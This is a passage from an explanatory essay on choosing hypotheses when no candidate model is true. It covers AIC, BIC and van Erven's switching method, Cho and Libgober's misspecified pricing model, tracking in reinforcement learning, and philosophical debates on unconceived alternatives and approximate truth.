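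The third quantity is the posterior probability of the class, which indicates which class probably contains the truth, if one of them does. It depends on the average probability that the hypotheses in the class assign to the data, weighted by their priors. A large class has many bad hypotheses that lower this average. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the result by subtracting half the natural logarithm of n for each coefficient, the same penalty as in the coin's description.

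In the example, with n observations, the best cubic beats the best line by an average of about 1 + 0.026n in log probability. AIC requires a gain of 2 for the two extra coefficients. The average gain exceeds this from 40 observations, which is also when the cubic starts to predict better. BIC requires a gain of log n, which the average gain exceeds only from about 160 observations.

### Finding the truth and forecasting well

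BIC's delay has a benefit. If the true curve were a straight line, AIC would still select the cubic over the line 13.5% of the time, however many observations the agent had. BIC would make this mistake with probability 1/n, which for samples of 1,000 observations is one sample in 1,000. BIC is therefore consistent, unlike AIC, meaning that its probability of selecting the true class approaches 1 as the number of observations grows.

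When no class is true, the delay brings the agent no benefit. In another simulation by van Erven and colleagues, the true curve was 2 for x between −½ and ½ and −2 everywhere else. No polynomial has such jumps, but polynomials of higher degree can approximate the curve more closely, so the best degree for forecasting keeps rising with the amount of data. AIC chose suitable degrees from about 300 observations. BIC and the Bayesian posterior chose much lower degrees and forecast considerably worse.

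AIC did not always forecast better, though. In the simulation with the true cubic, it had the lowest total loss after 1,000 observations but the highest over roughly the first 100, because it switched to complicated curves too early.

Some statisticians conclude that consistency is irrelevant because no class is true in practice. In a 2008 version of their paper, van Erven and colleagues disagree, because a scientist may want to know whether a variable affects the outcome at all, and sometimes it doesn't. A method that keeps adding irrelevant variables is then a poor guide. This is a good reason to want consistency for such questions, but it doesn't apply to someone who needs forecasts and has only false classes.

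### Switching as data accumulate

Van Erven and colleagues attribute the slow reaction of Bayesian methods to what they call the catch-up phenomenon. They demonstrate it by using two model classes to predict each character of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The first class bases its probabilities for the next character on only the last character, and the second uses the last two. The book contains 84 different symbols, so the first class has 6,972 probabilities to estimate and the second has 585,648.

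Over the first 26,000 characters, the simpler class has a total log loss 7,200 bits lower than the richer class. After that, the richer class forecasts better. But the posterior odds depend on total loss since the beginning of the book, so a Bayesian average that starts with equal weights gives most of its weight to the simpler class until about character 58,000, when the richer class has made up the whole deficit. This delay adds about 7,200 bits to the agent's total log loss.

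The remedy is to put the prior on schedules instead of classes. One schedule might be "use the simpler class for 26,000 characters, then the richer one". Updating works as usual, and the limit on extra log loss now applies to the best schedule. Under one prior that van Erven and colleagues suggest, a switch at exactly character 26,000 has a probability of about one in 676 million. This adds only 29 bits to the limit, and the choice of classes and the number of switches add a few more. In their test, this method began to follow the richer class almost as soon as that class forecast better.

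Van Erven and colleagues prove that switching is consistent under fairly weak conditions. In a broad range of problems where no class is true, its total loss is also about as low as that of the best possible selection rule. However, Yuhong Yang showed in 2005 that, roughly speaking, no method can both be consistent and have the best worst-case error at each sample size when one of the classes is true. Van Erven and colleagues avoid this conflict by adding up the loss over the whole sequence.

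Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that a large catch-up effect only shows that the models or priors were bad, and that the agent should replace them. An agent that averages over the two classes must consider such an effect almost impossible, because its prior gives a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ to any rival forecaster beating it by k bits. Van Erven and colleagues reply that correct priors may be impossible to obtain, and that a practitioner with little time has to do as well as possible with imperfect models. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a prior over switching schedules is itself a new prior, which the agent can adopt without finding a better model of English.

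### Good enough

Computation can be scarcer than data. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people with limited knowledge and computing ability set an acceptable level of performance and stop at the first option that reaches it, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. In his account, people lower the level if no option reaches it.

An agent can choose a model class in the same way. Suppose it has 1,000 observations of the curve, can measure forecasting errors accurately, and tries the simplest classes first. If it accepts an average squared error of up to 1.1, including the noise, it stops at a flat line, whose error is 1.054. If it accepts at most 1.02, it rejects flat lines, sloping lines and parabolas, and stops at the cubic, whose error is 1.004. If it requires 0.9 or less, no class qualifies, because the noise alone contributes 1.

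A false model class may even be good enough to find the best decision. In *Learning Underspecified Models*, Cho and Libgober (2022) study a monopolist that wants the simplest method that achieves the highest possible long-run profit. The firm fits a straight line to its sales figures. In each period, it charges the price that would be best if the line were correct, plus a small random amount, and then updates the line. Cho and Libgober prove that the firm's price approaches the one that is actually best for a wide range of curved demand functions.

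For example, suppose the good costs nothing to produce, and the share of customers who buy at price p is 1 − p². The best price is 0.577. The table assumes that the firm fits a new line at each price before changing the price, although Cho and Libgober's algorithm adjusts the line more gradually.

| Price | Share who buy | Slope of demand there | Best price on the fitted line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
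| 0.80 | 0.36 | −1.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.51 | 0.74 | −1.03 | 0.62 |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | −1.23 | 0.56 |
| 0.56 | 0.69 | −1.12 | 0.59 |
| 0.577 (limit) | 0.67 | −1.15 | 0.577 |

This works because a line fitted to a narrow band of prices has nearly the same height and slope there as the true curve. The firm needs only that height and slope to work out whether a slightly different price would bring in more revenue. If the line's best price is the one the firm already charges, no small change would raise revenue on the true curve either. The line can still give impossible predictions at other prices. At a price of 0.2, for example, the final line predicts that 110% of customers will buy. A firm that is certain of a false slope, as in Dai and colleagues' examples, can't match the curve even near the prices it charges.

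The proof has several conditions:

- As the price rises, a further small increase must drive away a growing fraction of the remaining buyers. Revenue then has only one peak. With two peaks, the firm could settle on the lower one.
- The slope of demand must not change abruptly.
- Demand must stay the same from period to period, with new buyers each time.
- The firm must keep experimenting, because sales at a single price reveal nothing about the slope. The experiments must also be small, or the line will average over the curvature.

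Under these conditions, the firm reaches a given accuracy within a time limit that is the same for every demand curve in the set. Cho and Libgober measure an algorithm's complexity by how many numbers it handles in each period. Their algorithm handles four: the line's intercept and slope, and the latest price and quantity. They prove that no simpler algorithm succeeds on every curve.

They also tested it on 5,000 demand curves with best prices between about 10 and 20. After 300,000 periods, the errors in the estimated best price averaged 0.008, with a variance of 0.0027. A more elaborate method, which estimates the whole demand curve from what buyers report they would pay, had a variance of 0.0102 with the same amount of data. It needed five times as much data to reduce this to 0.0035, but its average error was closer to zero.

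Cho and Libgober distinguish the claim "demand is linear" from the claim "the best price is the one that some linear demand curve would imply". The firm relies only on the second claim, which is true even though the first is false. In an earlier draft, they credit Omar Besbes and Assaf Zeevi with a related 2015 result, in which a firm that fits linear demand also learns the best price for a class of true demand curves.

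### Tracking instead of converging

The monopolist's line needs to be accurate only near the price it charges. A small agent can also keep changing its hypothesis to suit its present situation, which reinforcement learning researchers call tracking. This is an obvious strategy when the world changes, but Sutton, Koop and Silver argued in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) that it can help even when the world's rules stay fixed. They presented a simple problem in which a tracking algorithm outperforms every algorithm that converges, and found the same advantage in computer Go. A small evaluation function cannot be accurate for every Go position, but at any moment a player needs it to be accurate only for positions that the current game might reach.

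Suppose a machine alternates forever between two coins, tossing each 100 times before switching. The first lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. An agent can store only one number, its forecast of heads. If the forecast has to converge, the best value for it to converge to is 0.5. A tracking agent moves its forecast a tenth of the way toward 1 after each head and a tenth of the way toward 0 after each tail. Its forecasts are poor for a few tosses after each switch and good for the rest. The table gives the long-run average squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, and includes results for a fair coin for comparison.

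| Forecaster | Machine with two coins | Fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Tracking, step of a tenth | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Bayes' rule with 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The tracking agent should keep revising its forecast on the machine, because each revision brings the forecast closer to the probability of the next toss. On a fair coin, its revisions only follow noise and make the forecast worse. The same is true of the Bayesian agent's oscillation, which never brings it closer to the truth, however many times it switches.

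The Bayesian agent does badly on the machine for the opposite reason: it switches hypotheses too slowly. The first 100 tosses give heads a lead of about 80, and the next 100 only cancel that lead, so the agent favours 0.75 for almost all of the 0.1 coin's run. Later it may switch partway through a run, but it still favours the wrong hypothesis for about half of all tosses. This is the catch-up phenomenon again, except that here the best forecast never stops changing. In van Erven and colleagues' problems, the source is fixed, and the best class changes because the richer classes need time to learn. If one class is eventually best, their method stops switching.

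An agent can use tracking to compensate for limited capacity. If it could also count to 100, it could learn the machine's pattern and would then have no reason to revise anything. How often real agents need to track depends on how much they can store relative to what they have to predict. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis implies that many agents will always have too little capacity to stop tracking. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with Huh and colleagues' 2024 platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, a sufficiently trained agent might perform well in new situations without further learning.

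A larger memory may not help if the problem grows as well. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) analyses a decision-maker with a limited number of memory states. If memory grows faster than the complexity of the problem, the best learning rule approaches the performance of a Bayesian with unlimited memory. Otherwise it does not, and under a further assumption its performance eventually gets worse even as total memory increases. This supports the premise that capacity matters relative to the complexity of the world, but it does not test tracking.

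The results of experiments on tracking also depend on the environment, as the machine and the fair coin illustrate. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing test environments for agents that never stop learning change in unnatural ways and do not properly represent a small agent in a much larger world. Success in these tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent would benefit from tracking elsewhere.

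## Inquiry when the true answer has not been thought of

However well an agent chooses its model class, it can choose only among hypotheses that someone has thought of, and scientists have the same limitation. They often conclude that a theory is true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the winning theory may be only the best of a bad lot.

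### The bad lot

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Inference to the best explanation picks the best of the explanations that people have come up with.
- Nothing shows that the true explanation is likely to be among these.
- So being the best available explanation is not enough to justify believing it.

Van Fraassen and three co-authors restate the point in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997). They argue that even if the best explanation were generally true, people could still choose only among the explanations they had thought of.

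In *Is the Best Good Enough?*, Lipton (1993) states a more general form of the argument, which applies to any method of comparing theories. It grants that scientists rank theories reliably, so a true theory will probably come first if it is on the list. But a ranking does not show how probable the top theory is. If there is a 20% chance that the list includes the truth, the top theory has only a 20% chance of being true, even if the ranking is perfect. According to the argument, nobody knows how likely the list is to include the truth. For example, suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that its chance of heads is 0.25 or that it is 0.75. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the agent is right to rank 0.75 first, but both hypotheses may be false.

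Lipton argues that many decisions require more than a comparison. A doctor considering a drug with serious side effects has to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is likelier to work than any other drug. Lipton is answering the weaker view that science makes progress as long as each new theory is likelier than the one it replaces.

### Does good ranking require true beliefs?

One of Lipton's two replies to the argument is that scientists don't need a complete list of theories, because either a theory or its negation must be true. If they can reliably rank "the coin is the 0.75 coin" against "it is not", they know which to believe. But the negation is a catch-all, so it gives the data no definite probability. Lipton argues that ranking ordinary rivals already ranks negations. If 0.25 ranks above 0.75, then so does "not 0.75", because 0.25 implies it. However, this can only show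 that a theory ranks below its negation. To rank 0.75 above its negation, the agent would have to compare it with everything else the coin could be, including possibilities nobody has thought of.

The reply works better for modest claims. "The coin favours heads" and "the coin does not favour heads" are both definite enough to test if the agent can assume that the tosses are independent and the bias is fixed.

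Lipton's other reply is that reliable ranking depends on the theories scientists already accept, which they use to judge how plausible a new theory is, how their instruments work and what the data mean. If most of these background theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be unreliable. But the background theories were themselves ranked first on earlier lists, so they can be approximately true only if those lists often included approximately true theories. Anyone who grants that scientists rank reliably must therefore also grant that they are fairly good at thinking of true theories, which contradicts the argument's second premise.

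Lipton imagines two isolated scientific communities to show that a good method of ranking theories is not enough. Their methods are equally good, but one community was lucky enough to think of true theories in the past, while the other thought only of wildly false ones. The lucky community will now rank new theories more reliably.

This reply is effective against the claim that scientists could always rank well and never come near the truth, but it doesn't show that any particular theory is true. Suppose the true bias is 0.6. The agent with two coins can be right that tosses are independent and the bias is fixed, and can rank its hypotheses very reliably, even though none of them is true. Lipton accepts that scientists sometimes fail in this way.

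*The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti-realism* (2008) defends the original argument, saying that the inconsistency Lipton finds in it disappears once one understands the anti-realist's position. It limits the argument's conclusion to what theories claim about unobservable things. A critic could therefore try to grant that background theories are right about observable things and deny that they are right about anything else. Lipton suspects that even ranking theories by their observable predictions requires true background theories, but he doesn't argue for this. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds Lipton's reply unconvincing but also rejects van Fraassen's argument, because he thinks justification for believing an explanation doesn't depend on comparing it with rivals.

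Others change the rule of inference. Davey's *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (2024) allows an inference to the best explanation only when someone has certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. Davey acknowledges that this delays the inference until fairly late in an inquiry. Many philosophers instead require the best explanation to also be "good enough", but Dellsén's *Explanatory Consolidation* finds that there is still no satisfactory account of what "good enough" means. Fitting the data well is not sufficient, since an unknown rival could explain the data better.

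### What Darwin did not think of

The bad lot argument shows only that the truth might be missing from the list. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that history gives reason to expect that it is. He claims that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported well and that later scientists accepted. One of his main cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, which he also discusses in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*.

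Darwin published his theory of heredity, pangenesis, in 1868. It held that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which he called gemmules. These collect in the reproductive organs, and in the offspring they grow into parts like the ones they came from. The theory could explain why a trait sometimes skips a generation, because gemmules could lie dormant. It could also explain how offspring inherit changes to a parent's body during life, as Darwin believed they did, because a changed part would shed changed gemmules.

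In this picture the parent's body shapes the child's body. Darwin did not consider that the two might have a common cause. A parent and child could resemble each other because the same line of hereditary material shaped both, in which case the parent's nose has no influence on the child's. The family resemblances Darwin knew about fit this idea too, so he did not need new data to think of it.

Francis Galton tested Darwin's theory of pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours. If gemmules travelled in the blood, some of the offspring should have shown the donors' colouring, but none did. Darwin replied that he had never said gemmules travelled in the blood. Galton later developed a theory in which hereditary material was the common cause of the traits that parents and offspring share, but Darwin did not grasp this idea even when Galton suggested it to him.

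Gelman and Shalizi point out that Bayes' rule cannot give weight to a paradigm that had no weight before anyone stated it, so the rule would not have helped Darwin.

Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives as well. One objection is that science now searches much more widely, with computers and far more scientists than in 1868. How much this helps depends on whether the scientists search independently. If each of 10,000 researchers had a separate 0.1% chance of thinking of the missing theory, at least one would almost certainly find it. But if they all learned the same assumptions from the same textbooks, they might do little better than one researcher. Stanford suggests that failing to consider alternatives may be a general feature of human thought, which adding researchers would not change.

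Another objection is that past theories were partly right. Pangenesis was right that parents transmit material units of heredity, some of which can have no visible effect for a generation, but wrong about where those units come from. This is a fair defence of the theory in hindsight, but in 1868 Darwin had no way to tell which parts would last. A defender of today's theories would have to identify the lasting parts in advance.

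Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, treats Stanford's argument as a combination of two older ones, one that data never single out one theory and the other that most successful past theories were false. He suggests that the unconceived alternatives are a red herring. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, disagrees, arguing that unconceived alternatives help explain why science falls short when it does.

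I would add nothing to that exchange, but the size of Stanford's sample is a more serious weakness.

His three main cases, the theories of Darwin, Galton and August Weismann, all come from the early study of heredity. Darwin called his own theory, pangenesis, a provisional hypothesis. The cases show that able scientists can miss a good alternative, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens in physics or chemistry.

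### When a failed search counts as evidence

Scientists sometimes trust a theory more because they have looked hard for a rival and found none. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that such a failed search can support a theory even without new data about its subject. The search supports the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations, but not the claim that it is true.

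The proof works through the unknown number of rivals that satisfy the same constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. A failed search suggests that there are few of them, and a theory with few rivals is more likely to be the right one. The proof needs five conditions:

- Given the number of rivals, a failed search has no further bearing on whether the theory is adequate.
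- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
- More rivals never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- More rivals never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
- For at least two numbers of rivals that scientists consider possible, the larger number makes both a failed search and an adequate theory less likely.

Scientists must also not be certain that the number of rivals is infinite. To make this reasonable, Dawid and colleagues count versions that differ only in the value of a parameter as one theory. The hypotheses that a coin's probability of heads is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 would then count as one theory. A failed search for rivals could support the idea that the coin has a fixed bias, but not any particular bias. Dawid and colleagues give a similar example from physics. Before the Higgs particle was discovered,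 physicists trusted the general mechanism behind it because they knew of no alternative, but they had no particular trust in any specific version.

To see how much support a failed search can give a theory, suppose the theory has either one undiscovered rival or nine, with equal probability. Exactly one of the theories is adequate, and scientists were equally likely to think of any of them first. The theory they have then has a 50% chance of being adequate if there is one rival and a 10% chance if there are nine, so its overall chance is 30%. Suppose also that a search has a 30% chance of finding each rival if the problem is easy and a 1% chance if it is hard.

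| The problem | Chance that the theory is adequate | Chance after a failed search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known to be easy | 30% | 48% |
| Known to be hard | 30% | 31% |
| Equally likely to be easy or hard | 30% | 36% |

In the last case, the failed search also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 72%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this rival explanation. A failed search may support the hypothesis that the problem is too difficult for us more than it supports the theory.

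Many scientists would accept these conditions, but they guarantee only that the support is greater than zero. They can also fail. If hard problems tend to have more rival theories, a problem's difficulty is not independent of the number of rivals. Herzberg (2014) addresses the independence assumption with a more general theorem in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*. A more basic problem arises if the constraints on the search are wrong. Scientists who were certain that no theory satisfying their constraints was adequate would give their own theory zero probability, however few rivals it had, and a failed search could not change that. Darwin's constraints would have been wrong in this way if he had insisted that a parent's body must shape the child's.

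In *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, van Basshuysen (2015) objects that the proof begs the question, because it can convince only those who already accept that theories can gain support without empirical evidence. Tushar Menon argues that the support is significant only if scientists start with implausible beliefs about the number of rivals. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the required beliefs are plausible in a successful research field.

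Dawid and colleagues suggest basing beliefs about undiscovered alternatives to a theory on the field's record. If similar theories in the same research programme have often made successful predictions, there are probably few such alternatives. Stanford uses the record of heredity research to support the opposite conclusion. The two arguments have the same form, so choosing between them depends on which past theories are relevantly similar to the one in question.

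### Reversals and cycles

Another approach judges an inquiry by how directly it reaches the truth. A method that is guaranteed to reach the truth eventually can still draw any conclusion in the meantime. Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly therefore add a requirement, which *Realism, rhetoric, and reliability* explains in terms of two faults. A reversal occurs when an inquirer replaces a conclusion with one that contradicts it. A cycle occurs when the inquirer later returns to the rejected conclusion.

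Some reversals are unavoidable. Suppose a machine prints heads or tails at each step, forever, and the question is whether it will ever print tails. An inquirer who answers "never" must reverse that answer if tails appears. An inquirer who starts with "tails will appear" may have to reverse twice. If the machine keeps printing heads, this inquirer must eventually switch to "never", or the method would fail to reach the truth when the machine prints only heads. But tails may appear after the switch, and the inquirer must then return to the original answer. An inquirer who starts with "never" can avoid the second reversal.

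This example illustrates a general theorem about Ockham's razor, the preference for simple theories. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) criticizes people who appeal to the razor for leaving "simplicity" imprecise. Genin and Kelly, in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, define it exactly. Answer A is simpler than answer B if, whenever A is true, B is false but no data will ever refute B. "Never" is therefore simpler than "tails will appear." Genin and Kelly prove that any method that reaches the truth without cycles never chooses an answer while a simpler one is still possible.

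Avoiding needless reversals also requires patience. Suppose exactly one of two machines will eventually print tails, and an inquirer wants to know which. Neither answer is simpler than the other, and the inquirer can avoid the risk of reversing a guess by waiting for the first tails.

### When the truth is not among the answers

Genin and Kelly define a question as a division of all the possible worlds into answers, so one of the answers is always true. They require a method to succeed in every one of those worlds. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) states a similar limit. Its theorem guarantees that prediction errors will eventually stop only if the target belongs to the chosen class, and choosing that class is a separate commitment.

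Suppose the question is how many tails the machine will print in total, and the allowed answers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, but not "infinitely many". An inquirer who follows the razor answers with the number printed so far. If the machine is tossing a fair coin, the inquirer will change its answer at every tail, forever. There are no cycles, since the count never returns to an earlier value, but the inquirer never gets closer to the truth. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) describes agents with "switching tolerances", limits on how many times they are willing to change their minds. An agent with a tolerance of ten would reach its limit at the tenth tail, and the eleventh would give it a reason to doubt the question.

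One remedy is to look for the answer nearest the truth. The agent with two coins would then ask whether 0.25 or 0.75 is closer to the coin's true bias, with a tie as a third possible answer. Genin (2018), in *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*, extends the theory to random data. There, a tie counts as the simplest answer because, if the coin is exactly fair, no amount of data can rule out a very slight bias toward heads or tails. Under the razor, the agent should therefore answer "tie" until there is strong evidence against it. For example, it could answer "tie" as long as the share of heads after n tosses is within 1/∛n of one half, a margin of 0.1 after 1,000 tosses and 0.01 after a million. With probability one, this rule eventually settles on the right answer for every coin, including a fair one, for which the Bayesian agent would oscillate.

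Another remedy is to suspend judgement. The agent could answer "0.75" only when more than 70% of the tosses are heads, "0.25" only when fewer than 30% are, and nothing otherwise. The agent still reaches the truth if the coin has one of those two biases, and eventually stops answering if the coin is fair. This rule is slower, though, and after 100 tosses of a 0.75 coin the agent still gives no answer about 15% of the time. If the true bias is 0.72, the agent also settles on the false answer "0.75".

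The agent could also change the question, for example by asking whether each toss depends on the one before. Genin and Kelly's standard compares methods for answering one fixed question, so it does not indicate when to change the question. The failure of every answer on a predictive check is a better reason to do so than a count of reversals.

### Belief, acceptance and approximate truth

An inquirer who has only false answers still has to decide what attitude to take to the best of them. The textbook model of a pendulum is a convenient test case because it is known to be false. It assumes no friction and tiny swings, and it gives a one-metre pendulum a period of 2.01 seconds, however wide the swing.

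Nobody who understands the model can consistently believe all of it, since it implies that the pendulum will never stop. But people can believe more cautious claims drawn from it. When a real pendulum swings 20 degrees to each side, its period is about 0.8% longer than the formula gives, so the claim that the formula is right to within 1% is true.

Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at empirical adequacy, so a scientist who accepts a theory need believe only what it implies about observable things. Even that is too much to believe of the frictionless pendulum model, which implies that a pendulum never stops, because anyone can watch one stop. Lipton also points out that the bad lot argument applies to empirical adequacy as well as to truth, since scientists may not have thought of an empirically adequate theory either.

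A weaker kind of acceptance is to use the model for a purpose that tolerates its errors. For ten swings of 20 degrees, the formula gives 20.1 seconds and the true time is 20.2, which is close enough for a classroom. A clock designed with the same formula for the same swing would lose about 11 minutes a day. Someone can discover the error by timing the pendulum, without a list of rival theories. The bad lot becomes a problem again when someone uses the model outside the conditions in which it has been tested.

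The remaining attitude is to believe that the model is approximately true. Approximate truth needs a definition, and Karl Popper's attempt at one failed. As Genin recounts, Popper proposed that a theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and fewer false ones. David Miller and Pavel Tichý showed in 1974 that, under this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than any other. A false theory that gains a true consequence also gains a false one, which joins the new truth to a falsehood the theory still implies. Suppose a better model of the pendulum correctly implies that wide swings take longer but still ignores friction. It also implies "wide swings take longer and the pendulum never stops", which is false and which the old model did not imply.

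Later definitions instead measure a theory's distance from the truth, which depends on the quantity being compared. The pendulum model is nearly right about the period of a narrow swing, but the true period of a 90-degree swing is 18% longer than it predicts, and it wrongly predicts that the pendulum never stops. Calling a model "approximately true" is therefore informative only when the quantity and margin of error are specified, and it then becomes a cautious claim that someone can believe outright.
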